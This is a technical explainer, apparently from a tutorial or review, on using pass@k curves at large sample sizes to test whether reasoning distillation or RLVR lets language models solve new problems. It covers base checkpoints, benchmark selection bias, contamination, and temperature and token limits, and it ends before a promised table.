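# Testing whether reasoning distillation lets a model solve new problems: pass@k curves at large sample sizes

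## What the test asks: new problems solved, or the same problems solved more often

Reasoning distillation trains a language model, the student, on the written reasoning of a stronger model, the teacher. The base model is the exact checkpoint, or saved set of weights, from which the student's training starts. The teacher works through many problems, in mathematics or programming for example, and writes out its step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before each final answer. Supervised fine-tuning on these traces then adjusts the student's weights so that each token (a word or piece of a word) of the teacher's text becomes more probable given the tokens before it.

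The standard example of reasoning distillation comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter student then outscored GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on mathematical benchmarks. Both are general-purpose models that don't produce long reasoning traces.

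Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without a teacher. The model writes its own attempts, a program checks each final answer against the known solution or runs the code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. The checking program replaces the reward model, a second network that earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots used to predict which responses people would prefer. A model trained with RLVR therefore learns only from text it wrote itself, whereas a distilled student learns from a teacher's text, which it might never have written.

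Both methods usually raise benchmark scores, which can happen in two ways. The trained model may answer correctly more often on problems that the base model already solved occasionally. This is called sharpening, and it saves the user repeated attempts. The trained model may also solve problems that the base model would not have solved in any practical number of attempts, which is called expansion.

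The usual score averages success over a single attempt at each problem, so it cannot show whether a model solves new problems or solves the same ones more often. For example, a base model might solve five of ten problems on 20% of attempts and never solve the other five, for a score of 10%. One student solves the first five on 40% of attempts and still never solves the rest, while another solves all ten on 20% of attempts. Both students score 20%, but only the second solves new problems. Fifty attempts per problem would separate them, because the first student would almost certainly solve five problems and the second all ten. A model can also beat another on single attempts yet be less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, as Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) show in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*.

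### Success rate and pass@k

A language model picks its tokens at random, according to probabilities that it computes at each step, so the same problem can go well on one attempt and badly on the next. The success rate p is the probability that one sampled response to a given problem is correct. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

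pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a benchmark of N problems with success rates p_1, ..., p_N, pass@k is the average of these values:

pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k].

At k = 1, pass@k is the ordinary single-attempt score. At larger k, the formula must be applied to each problem before averaging. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) show three programming problems that their model Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. The average at k = 1 is 0.36. At k = 100, the first two are practically certain to be solved, the third has reached 0.39, and the average is 0.80. Putting the average rate of 0.36 into the formula would instead give almost 1, even though the hardest problem still goes unsolved in most sets of 100 attempts. For such a problem, pass@k grows roughly as k × p while that product is small, which is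 why the right-hand end of a pass@k curve depends heavily on rare successes.

Pass@k comes from code generation. Chen and colleagues credit its use to Kulal and colleagues (2019), who worked on translating pseudocode into programs. Many different programs can do the same job, so running a set of tests is a better way to check whether a program works than comparing it with one reference solution. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 samples passed. Chen and colleagues also supplied the finite-sample estimator that later studies use to draw pass@k curves.

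Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and called the share of problems solved by at least one sample coverage. Some small models improved greatly. Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on the competitive programming problems of CodeContests, and Pythia-160M's rose from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems. But all eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, stayed at zero on CodeContests after 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia training data contained too little code.

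In practice, coverage is useful only if someone can pick out the correct sample. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, while accuracy from choosing an answer by majority vote or with a reward model rose at most from 40.50% to 41.41%. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set this practical problem aside and used pass@k to test a model's limits. They count a problem as within a model's potential scope if any of k samples solves it, and they reason that training that improves reasoning should bring more problems into that scope. The experimenter samples the base and trained models on the same problems and compares their curves at large k. If the base model catches up, the trained model's early lead was mostly sharpening. If the lead persists, it is evidence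 of expansion, at least at that number of samples.

### A gain in format alone

The comparison can filter out gains that come only from presenting answers better. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if the checker can read the final answer and the reasoning behind it is sound, and that the two are independent. The success rate p is then the chance of a readable answer times the chance of sound reasoning. A base model that writes a readable answer 20% of the time and reasons soundly 5% of the time has p = 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If its student learns only to make every answer readable, the student has p = 1 × 0.05 = 0.05.

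| Success rate per attempt | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.96 | about 1 |
| Base model, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.994 |
| Base model with a far lower rate, 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.006 | 0.05 |

With one attempt per problem, the student scores five times as high as it did before distillation. With 512 attempts, the difference nearly disappears, as it should for a student whose reasoning has not improved.

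Such gains are realistic. Yue and colleagues observed that base models often produce unformatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contains no worked examples, but still give correct, properly formatted answers with enough samples. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that a base model's answers often didn't match the format the checker accepted. For example, the model wrote fractions in the wrong notation or put spaces between the letters of a palindrome. The researchers clarified the prompts and broadened the rules for reading answers before making any comparisons.

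In the last row of the table, a base model with a success rate of 0.0001 reaches only about 5% at k = 512. Most runs would therefore record no success, and the problem would look the same as one the model cannot solve. Yet the low rate might come mainly from formatting rather than weak reasoning. For example, a model that reasons soundly 5% of the time but writes a readable answer only once in 500 attempts has p = 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001. A student that only fixed the format would then appear to solve a new problem. A large k removes this apparent gain only if the base model is likely to succeed at least once in k samples.

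Wu and colleagues report a task on dice probabilities where the conclusion depended on the number of samples, even after they corrected for format. They compared ProRL, the product of a long RLVR run, with the model it was trained from, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student. That base model was itself distilled. ProRL solved 18% of the problems on one attempt and all of them by k = 32. The base model solved none at k = 1, 46% at k = 512 and 100% at k = 8,192. Someone who stopped at 512 samples would have wrongly concluded that RLVR had made more than half of the problems newly solvable.

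### Why the solvable set needs a threshold

Defining a problem as new to the student if the base model would never solve it at any budget raises two difficulties. No experiment can establish that the base model would never solve it, since any run of failures, however long, is compatible with a small positive p. Language models also give every possible token some probability, because softmax, the function that turns their internal scores into token probabilities, never returns exactly zero. According to *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022), even unrealistic continuations necessarily receive some probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so under full sampling every finite text within the length limit has some chance of appearing, including correct solutions.

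Brown and colleagues conclude that any such model achieves perfect coverage with unlimited samples. Yue and colleagues note that even uniform sampling from the token dictionary would produce a correct solution at an astronomically large k. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a uniform draw hits one particular 100-token solution with a probability of about 10^−518. If "solvable" means p > 0, then every model can solve every problem that has a correct answer of permitted length, and by definition training cannot expand the set of problems a model can solve.

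Most experiments do not use full sampling. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p, or nucleus, sampling to keep the many improbable tokens from spoiling the text. At each step the sampler keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen value, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.16, 0.03 and 0.01. With top-p at 0.95, the sampler keeps the first two, which together make 0.96. It then cannot produce any text that needs the third token at this point, however many samples are drawn. With top-p at 0.98, it keeps the third token as well. If every correct solution to a problem depends on tokens that the sampler removes, p is exactly zero, but this is a property of the model and sampler together. This has some practical importance because the experiments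 of Chen, Yue and Wu and their colleagues all used a top-p of 0.95.

The way out is to ask for more than a bare possibility. Kim and colleagues count a problem as within a model's distribution if its success rate exceeds a small threshold ε, typically between 0.01 and 0.001. Wu and colleagues use the same kind of definition and tie it to the decoding protocol, including the temperature (a setting that makes the sampler favour probable tokens more or less strongly) and any truncation such as top-p. The solvable set of a model M is then

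S_ε(M) = {problems i : p_i > ε},

where p_i is the total probability of all responses that the checker accepts, under stated sampling settings. Sharpening is a higher success rate on problems already in the base model's solvable set. Expansion is the addition of problems from outside it.

Whether a gain counts as sharpening or expansion can depend on the threshold ε. A problem that the base model solves at a rate of 0.0001 is outside its solvable set at ε = 0.001 but inside it at ε = 0.00001. In the format example, the success rate is 0.01 for the base model and 0.05 for the student. The gain is sharpening at ε = 0.001, because both rates are above the threshold, but expansion at ε = 0.02, because only the student's rate is. A claim of expansion has no definite meaning without a threshold and sampling settings.

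The number of samples sets a threshold of its own, though a blurred one. As Wu and colleagues note, n samples will rarely catch a success whose probability is far below 1/n. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give the exact relation. Let G(τ) be the share of problems with a success rate of at least τ. Then

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

Pass@k is thus a weighted average of the share of problems solved at every threshold. At k = 1 all thresholds count equally. As k grows, more of the weight falls on thresholds near zero, and the weighted average threshold is 1/(k + 1), or about 0.002 at k = 512. Dragoi and colleagues regard this as a defect, because a very low threshold also counts problems solved by luck. On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, their base model reached a pass@k of 1 at 8,192 samples, which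 they attribute to the small number of possible answers. A useful threshold must be higher than the rate at which a model could guess the right answer.

### The reinforcement learning result

Interest in running this test on distilled models grew out of what Yue and colleagues found for RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection, using GRPO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. On these training problems, where RLVR had its best chance, pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 26.1% while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 66.3%, a drop of about 18 problems that may be noise. With further training, pass@1 reached 42.5% and pass@256 fell to 64.3%, so the model solved the problems about four times as often as its base model but solved slightly fewer of them within 256 attempts. Five other algorithms left pass@256 on these problems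 between 65.5% and 67.7%. In slides for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Yue and colleagues attributed the gain mainly to problems that the base model already solved at a low rate, which is sharpening. Wu and colleagues later compared solved problems one by one and found more losses than gains in every RLVR model they tested, with 175 lost and 48 gained for one version of ProRL. The distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested, however, stayed above its base model along the whole curve.

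## Choosing the models and the problems to compare

### The student's true base

A pass@k comparison can show what distillation added only if the two models differ in nothing else. The experimenter therefore needs the exact checkpoint from which the student's training started, and the student's name doesn't always reveal it. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and not from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. On the model card for *DeepSeek-R1*, the company lists the bases of all six students:

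| Student | Base model |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |

The students were trained from different kinds of models. The two smallest Qwen students come from models specialized for mathematics, and the two larger ones come from general models. The 70B student comes from a model that was already instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow users' requests.

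Secondary sources sometimes contradict the list. A table in the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the 14B student's base as Qwen2.5-Math-14B, and the card for an AMD-optimised copy of a *DeepSeek-R1* student gives the 7B student's base as Qwen2.5-7B. The card for Open-R1's *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, an open replication of DeepSeek's 7B student, names a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in its text but Qwen2.5-7B in its sidebar. The sidebar probably shows an earlier ancestor instead of the direct base, since Qwen developed the mathematical model from the general one.

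Comparing a distilled student with a relative of its true base can show a large gain where there was little or none. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 1,024 attempts at each of 181 hard competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B left 120 problems unsolved, Qwen2.5-Math-7B left 101, and DeepSeek's 7B student left 99. The student therefore appears to gain 21 problems over the general model, but it gains only two over its true base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At 1.5 billion parameters, the general model left 145 problems unsolved, and the mathematical model and the student left 115 each, so an apparent gain of 30 problems falls to zero. These counts are a poor measure of distillation, because the selection of problems worked against the 7B student and the token limits worked against the bases. But they do show how much of an apparent gain can come from the base's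 extra mathematical training.

The model card may also list changes other than fine-tuning. DeepSeek slightly altered its student models' configurations and their tokenizers, which split text into tokens, and it asks users to run the models with DeepSeek's settings. Open-R1 raised the base frequency of RoPE, the mechanism that encodes each token's position, from 10,000 to 300,000 so that the model could train on texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

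Context length matters because reasoning traces are long. The mathematical samples in the training data for *DeepSeek-R1*'s students average 6,094 tokens, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues stopped generation from the Qwen2.5-Math models at 4,096 tokens. If a student needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem, its base model may fail only because it can't generate that many. For Open-R1, the exact starting checkpoint is the altered model before fine-tuning. Sampling both it and the original model would show how much the alteration itself changes the curve.

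### Distilled models as starting points for RLVR

Many RLVR studies start from a distilled model and call it "the base". That is correct for the RLVR stage, but it can hide much of the model's earlier training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists two 7B models trained with RLVR, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which scored 69.8% on the AIME 2024 competition, and Oat-Zero-7B, which scored 43.3%. Skywork started from DeepSeek's 7B student, which already scored 55.5%, while Oat-Zero started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RLVR added about 14 points to the student's score, but the student was already about 12 points ahead of Oat-Zero's final score before that training began.

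ProRL has the same problem. Liu and colleagues state in the title of their 2025 report that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". DeepSeek had first distilled R1 into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and Liu and colleagues then applied RLVR to the resulting student. Comparing ProRL with that student measures what RLVR added to a model that had already learned from a teacher. If ProRL solves a problem that the student doesn't, it may still be relying on reasoning that the student learned from R1, so the comparison can't show what RLVR alone would have done for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Comparing ProRL with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B would measure distillation and RLVR together, without separating their effects.

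Some of the gain from RLVR may even come from repairing a side effect of distillation. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 RLVR models with their starting models, all of which already wrote long reasoning traces. Yang tested the second version of ProRL on physics problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the same limit used in its training. The starting model often reached the limit before it gave an answer, and ProRL's whole gain came from finishing within the limit. RLVR would have had less of this problem to correct in a model that never learned to write long traces.

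DeepSeek's 1.5B model is the student in a test of distillation, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is the base, but it is the base in a test of ProRL. Yue and colleagues use the clearer term "start model" in their list of RLVR experiments, and giving the full name of every checkpoint removes any ambiguity about which model is meant.

### Other models worth sampling

Sampling only the base model and the student can show that the pass@k curve moved, but not why. Yue and colleagues added Oat-Zero, an RLVR model trained from the same base, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of that base, to their 7B comparison. The teacher and a model trained on its own correct answers are also useful.

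Comparing the RLVR model with its base tests whether practice on problems with checkable answers is enough to raise coverage without a teacher. If the RLVR model's curve rises at large k as much as the student's, the teacher's traces were not necessary. Kim and colleagues used the 1.5B version of Oat-Zero in this role, and its pass@256 on MATH500 was 97.0%, almost the same as its base's 97.2%. The RLVR model must be trained from the same base as the student, which rules out models such as Skywork's that started from a distilled student.

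Training the base model on its own correct answers tests whether fine-tuning alone explains the gain, since fine-tuning on any set of correct solutions can teach a model to format its answers and to stop when it has finished. Kim and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 256 times on each of 7,500 training problems, kept up to eight correct answers per problem and fine-tuned the model on them. Accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.7% on the training problems but only from 62.6% to 63.4% on test problems. When they trained the same base model on the RLVR model's answers instead, test accuracy reached 74.2%, so most of the gain depended on which model wrote the answers. These are single-attempt scores, and a study of coverage would need the self-trained model's whole pass@k curve.

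Comparing the distilled model with an instruction-tuned version of the same base model helps rule out the possibility that general training in following requests produced the gain. Instruction tuning can raise or lower coverage. In the *MATH-Beyond* counts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct left 117 problems unsolved, compared with 101 for its base model, while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct left 124, compared with 145 for its base model. The developer's instruction data may also contain solutions from stronger models, which would make the instruction-tuned model partly a distilled model too.

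The teacher's curve shows whether the student had anything to learn on these problems. If the teacher also fails on a problem, the student's failure is weak evidence about distillation. Before using traces from their teacher, QwQ-32B, Kim and colleagues checked that it had higher coverage than the student. If the student solves problems that its teacher never does, the experimenter should check for lucky guesses and marking errors before concluding that the student has an ability the teacher lacks.

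Of the four, the self-trained model is probably the most informative, because its training differs from the student's mainly in which model wrote the solutions. It usually requires a new training run, while the other three can often be downloaded.

### Room for new problems

A student can raise coverage only by solving problems that its base model leaves unsolved. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 97.2% on MATH500 at k = 256, leaving 14 of the 500 problems unsolved. A student that solved every problem would raise coverage by only 2.8 percentage points, and one that solved half of the remaining 14 would raise it by 1.4. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that many open base models solve nearly all of MATH500 and AIME 2024 within 1,024 attempts. On such tests, the two curves may meet at large k only because the base leaves almost no problems for the student to add.

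A smaller test can leave a larger share of its problems unsolved. Kim and colleagues found that the same base model levelled off at 56.7% on AIME 2025, or 17 of 30 problems. The other 13 make up 43% of the test, so new solutions would be easy to see on the curve. But 13 problems give about as many chances to observe expansion as MATH500 does, and each one moves the AIME score by 3.3 points. An experimenter should therefore report the number of unsolved problems as well as the percentage, and count how many of them the teacher can solve.

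How hard people find a problem doesn't reliably predict whether it leaves a model room to improve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had GPT-5 rate their problems on a ten-point scale meant to match human judgement. The median rating was only 4, and no problem in their hardest subset scored above 6.5. They also rejected DeepMath-103K and Big-Math, two large collections designed to be solvable. Llama-3.1-8B needed only a few attempts to solve those problems.

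### How MATH-Beyond was built and what it found

*MATH-Beyond* is a set of problems that open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail to solve even with many attempts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues began with 53,682 problems from two training collections, DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR. They kept those with whole-number answers and removed any that were multiple-choice, contained Chinese text or referred to images, which left 34,515. DeepSeek's 7B student then made 16 attempts at each problem, and the researchers discarded every problem it solved. From a random sample of the rest, they kept the problems for which o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini reached the listed answer within two attempts. They then removed exact copies of items from standard tests, leaving 184 problems.

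Twenty-one models then made 1,024 attempts at each problem, which took more than 20,000 hours on A100 processors. The full benchmark consists of the 181 problems that at least one model failed to solve. All 11 models that the researchers classed as base models failed a core set of 41. The benchmark also has a separate list of the problems each model failed. A model trained from one of these models is tested on its starting model's list, and its expansion rate is the share of those problems that it solves within 1,024 attempts.

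The table converts the published rates into numbers of problems. The paper does not report the last column, which is calculated from the total number of problems each trained model left unsolved.

| Trained model | Starting model | Training | Starting model failed | Newly solved | Solved before, now failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | RLVR | 115 | 9 (8%) | 31 |
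| ProRL, version 2 | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | RLVR | 115 | 11 (10%) | 38 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | RLVR | 115 | 6 (5%) | 33 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | DeepSeek's 7B student | RLVR | 99 | 21 (21%) | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Distillation | 112 | 66 (59%) | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66%) | 13 |

The benchmark reports results for two distilled students, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and both solved far more new problems than any RLVR model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues caution that the training set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. They give no expansion rate for DeepSeek's students, which they treat as base models because people often train them further. A rate can't be calculated from the core of 41 problems either, because that set includes only problems that DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B students both failed to solve.

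### The bias from selecting on failures

Selecting problems because one model failed on them makes that model look weaker than it is. Suppose a base model has a success rate of 0.001 on each of 100 problems. In 1,024 attempts per problem, it will solve about 64 of them and miss 36. If a benchmark keeps only those 36, a second run of the same model will solve about 23 of them. An experimenter who assumed the base model still scored zero would report an expansion rate of 64% for a model that had received no further training.

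The effect is large in real data. Yang examined 121 cases in which an RLVR model had solved a physics problem that its starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. Given 56 more attempts, the starting model solved 87 of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore tell users to sample the base again before they train it. Kim and colleagues faced a milder form of the problem when they plotted their MATH500 curves for the 50 problems on which the base had done worst. That choice makes differences easier to see but also favours whichever model is compared with the base, unless the base's curve comes from new samples.

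Selecting problems by the student's failures biases the comparison in the opposite direction. *MATH-Beyond* kept only problems that DeepSeek's 7B student had failed 16 times. A problem that this student solves on one attempt in ten had a 19% chance of being kept, and one that it solves half the time had almost no chance. The screen therefore removed the clearest cases of expansion, where the student succeeds often and its base never does. Qwen2.5-Math-7B left 101 problems unsolved and its student left 99, but this near tie can't show that distillation added nothing.

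Testing only the problems that the base model fails also leaves out any problems that a model stops solving after training. The second version of ProRL solves 11 problems that its starting model failed, so its expansion rate on those failures is positive. But on the full set of 181 problems, it fails 38 that its starting model solved, so its coverage fell. The two Qwen3 students also lost problems, but gained many more.

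Keeping only problems that a model can solve creates the opposite difficulty. Yang's main physics set contains only problems that one 8B model solved at least sometimes, which limits how many new problems any other model could solve. To check the result, Yang also tested the models on 671 physics problems without this filter. The safest choice is to fix the problem set before sampling either model, for example by source or date. If the experimenter must select problems that a model failed, they should use one batch of samples to choose the problems and a separate batch to measure the models.

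### Contamination of the base and the student

Even a well-chosen problem set can mislead if a model has seen the problems before. A base model that has memorised an answer can produce it without solving the problem. This raises the base model's coverage, leaves the student less room to improve on it and makes distillation look less useful than it is. The student starts with the same memorised answers, but fine-tuning may make it less likely to reproduce them, and the resulting drop in coverage could look like a loss of reasoning ability.

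Contamination is a particular concern for Qwen2.5, the family behind four of DeepSeek's six students. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examined why random or even incorrect rewards had improved Qwen2.5 models in some studies but seldom helped models such as Llama. It found that Qwen2.5's pre-training on web text had left it open to contamination on MATH500, AMC and AIME, so results on those tests may be unreliable. The paper therefore introduced RandomCalculation, which generates new arithmetic problems of any length and difficulty. No model can have memorised these problems, though they test a much narrower skill than competition mathematics. Repeating the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and its student is also useful, because a result that appears only in the Qwen family may depend on what Qwen had memorised.

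Contamination of the teacher's traces has the opposite effect. If a test problem is among the teacher's prompts, the student may train on a full solution and later reproduce it, which looks exactly like expansion. DeepSeek's training set contains 395,285 mathematical samples. The company kept only correct responses for its reasoning data, so an overlap with a public test would usually give the student a correct solution. Developers can search for matching text and delete it, but the search may miss reworded problems.

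A base model may also have learned from other models' answers during pre-training, in which case comparing it with its distilled student may understate what a teacher can add. DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the web pages used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1. For one experiment, DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B as the base because it was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1.

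Release dates can rule out direct copying for both models. DeepSeek released its students on 20 January 2025, and the AIME 2025 competition took place in February, so neither the students nor their older bases can have trained on its questions, although they may have seen similar ones. Students distilled from R1 later, such as Open-R1's, need a separate check because their developers could have collected traces on the AIME 2025 problems.

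The same reasoning weakens the most striking result from *MATH-Beyond*, Qwen3's expansion rates of 59% and 66%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues chose DAPO-Math-17K partly because it appeared after DeepSeek-R1, but Qwen3 came out after both DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR, so its training data could have included these problems. The collections also draw on older competitions, so many of the questions were probably online long before either collection appeared. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 did well because its training data resembled their benchmark. Its expansion rates may reflect better reasoning, familiarity with the problems, or both, and testing it on problems written after its release would help to separate the two.

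## Sampling both models fairly and checking that correct answers were earned

A model's success rate depends partly on the sampling settings, so the experimenter has to choose a prompt, temperature, top-p value and response limit before comparing any curves. Even identical settings can suit one model better than the other. Scoring can also favour one model, because a response with faulty reasoning may still end in the correct answer.

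### Prompt template

A prompt template is the fixed text around each problem. It usually contains an instruction, such as a request to reason step by step, and special markers that separate the user's message from the model's response. A student has trained on thousands of examples in one template, but its base model may never have trained on that template. Testing both models with it can lower the base model's success rate and leave the student's unchanged.

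Yue and colleagues gave the base and RLVR models the same zero-shot prompt (one without worked examples). People often give base models a few worked examples, but Yue and colleagues left them out because the examples might change how the base model reasons. In most cases the prompt came from the RLVR training, so only the RLVR model had trained with it. Their published templates include none for the distilled student.

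*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025), a study of how training changes the variety of a model's solutions, used different templates for different models. The template for DeepSeek's students ends with a marker that opens a section of reasoning, so the student starts working through the problem at once. The Qwen base models received an ordinary chat template. The researchers expected these models to do best with no template, since they had not learned its markers in pre-training, but kept one so that the models would stop cleanly and the results would match earlier work. This may have reduced the number of correct answers from the base models.

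Small details of the prompt can matter too. Matsutani and colleagues told the 1.5B models to answer only in English, because some responses mixed English with Chinese. For one programming test, Yue and colleagues ended the prompt with the opening of a Python code block to get both models to write code. With this prompt, they obtained a pass@1 of 28.6%, close to the published 29.7%. Reproducing a known score is an easy way to check that the prompt works, and the experimenter can do it for both models.

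### Temperature and top-p

The sampler applies a temperature T by dividing the model's score for each token by T before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose a correct solution needs a token that the base model gives a probability of 0.10, and one other token has the remaining 0.90. At T = 0.6, the probability of the needed token falls to about 0.025. Most samplers apply top-p after temperature, so with top-p at 0.95, the other token now exceeds the threshold by itself. The sampler removes the needed token, and the base model can never write this solution. At T = 1, the sampler would keep both tokens. A student that gives each token a probability of 0.50 keeps both at either temperature, so the lower temperature blocks this solution only for the base model.

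Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. When they tried other temperatures, the base model got worse above 1.0 because its text became less coherent, while the RLVR model stayed fairly stable. A comparison at a high temperature would therefore have favoured the RLVR model.

They also tested whether the RLVR model had lower coverage only because its responses varied less. They measured this with entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the RLVR model's entropy was 0.22 at T = 0.6. Raising the temperature to 0.9 brought it to 0.47, about the same as the base model's. The RLVR model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the gap in coverage. Both checks covered only base and RLVR models, so they don't show that 0.6 is a good temperature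 for a distilled student.

Even for one model, sampling at a single temperature may miss problems that the model can solve. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) drew 1,024 samples per problem at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2. Qwen3-4B, a distilled student, solved 18 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at T = 0.6, and 22 when successes at any temperature counted. The larger number of samples doesn't seem to explain the gain, because the model still solved two fewer problems with 13,312 samples at one temperature than with varied temperatures. Results on individual problems are less convincing. The model solved one problem twice in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9, but a model with a constant success rate of 2 in 1,024 would also fail all 1,024 attempts about 13% of the time.

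Varying the temperature for only one model can change the result of a comparison. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, an RLVR model trained from it. At a single temperature, Qwen3-4B never caught up with Polaris. When sampled over temperatures from 0.0 to 1.4, it matched Polaris, with each model failing three of the 30 problems. But they sampled Polaris only at T = 1.4, and it might also have solved more problems if sampled at more temperatures.

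The best temperature also depends on the number of samples. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured four models' success rates at 16 to 38 temperatures, typically with 1,500 samples per problem at each. The best mixture of temperatures beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k. Choosing a single temperature to suit k removed much of that advantage. *CarBoN* (2025) likewise reports that low temperatures work best for a few samples and higher ones for many.

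A temperature chosen for its pass@1 may therefore understate coverage. A fairer procedure is to try several temperatures for each model on a separate set of problems, pick the temperature with the highest pass@k at the largest planned k, and use it in the real test. The two models may end up with different temperatures.

### Response length

Yue and colleagues state a maximum response length of 16,384 tokens, but Matsutani and colleagues report that the accompanying code set a maximum of 4,096 in vLLM, the software that ran the models. This maximum covers the prompt and the response together, so it would have overridden the 16,384-token limit. It is unclear which limit applied to the published curve of the distilled student.

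A limit of 4,096 tokens hurts a long-reasoning student much more than its base, because a response cut off before the final answer counts as wrong even if its reasoning was good. DeepSeek's students were trained on long traces and often need more tokens. Karan and Du (2025) found in *Reasoning with Sampling* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages only 600 tokens per response on MATH500, so the limit probably affects few of its attempts there. If Yue and colleagues did sample the student at 4,096 tokens, their curve understates its pass rate, and distillation had a larger effect than they reported.

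Matsutani and colleagues confirmed that the short limit substantially lowers pass@k for models built on DeepSeek's students. They raised the limit to 16,000 tokens but kept Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 4,096 because those models can't handle longer texts. This removes the bias against the student but may create one against the base, because the student can now use almost four times as many tokens per attempt.

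A higher token limit might help the base model finish a response that is still making progress, but it would not help one that is repeating itself. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, sampled Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Its responses averaged 3,248 tokens, 12.2% gave no final answer and 6.7% ended in repetition. For each model, the experimenter should report how many responses reached the limit and how many of those were repeating themselves.

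Other pairs of models avoid the problem. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B accept longer texts, so Matsutani and colleagues could sample both models and their students with a limit of 16,000 tokens. For the Qwen2.5-Math pairs, the experimenter can apply the base's 4,096-token limit to the student's existing samples by marking every longer response wrong. This gives the same result as stopping generation there, because a limit doesn't affect the tokens before it. If the student still leads, extra room can't fully explain its lead. If the lead disappears, the student may have learned new mathematics that it can only use in long responses, or it may just have benefited from more working space.

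### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

Pass@k curves usually compare equal numbers of samples, although a student's sample can take far more compute than its base model's. Generating 64 student samples of 16,000 tokens each uses as many tokens as generating 250 base-model samples of 4,096 tokens each.

The table shows a problem that the student solves on 0.3% of attempts and the base on 0.1%, assuming that every response uses its full limit. The number of samples is in brackets.

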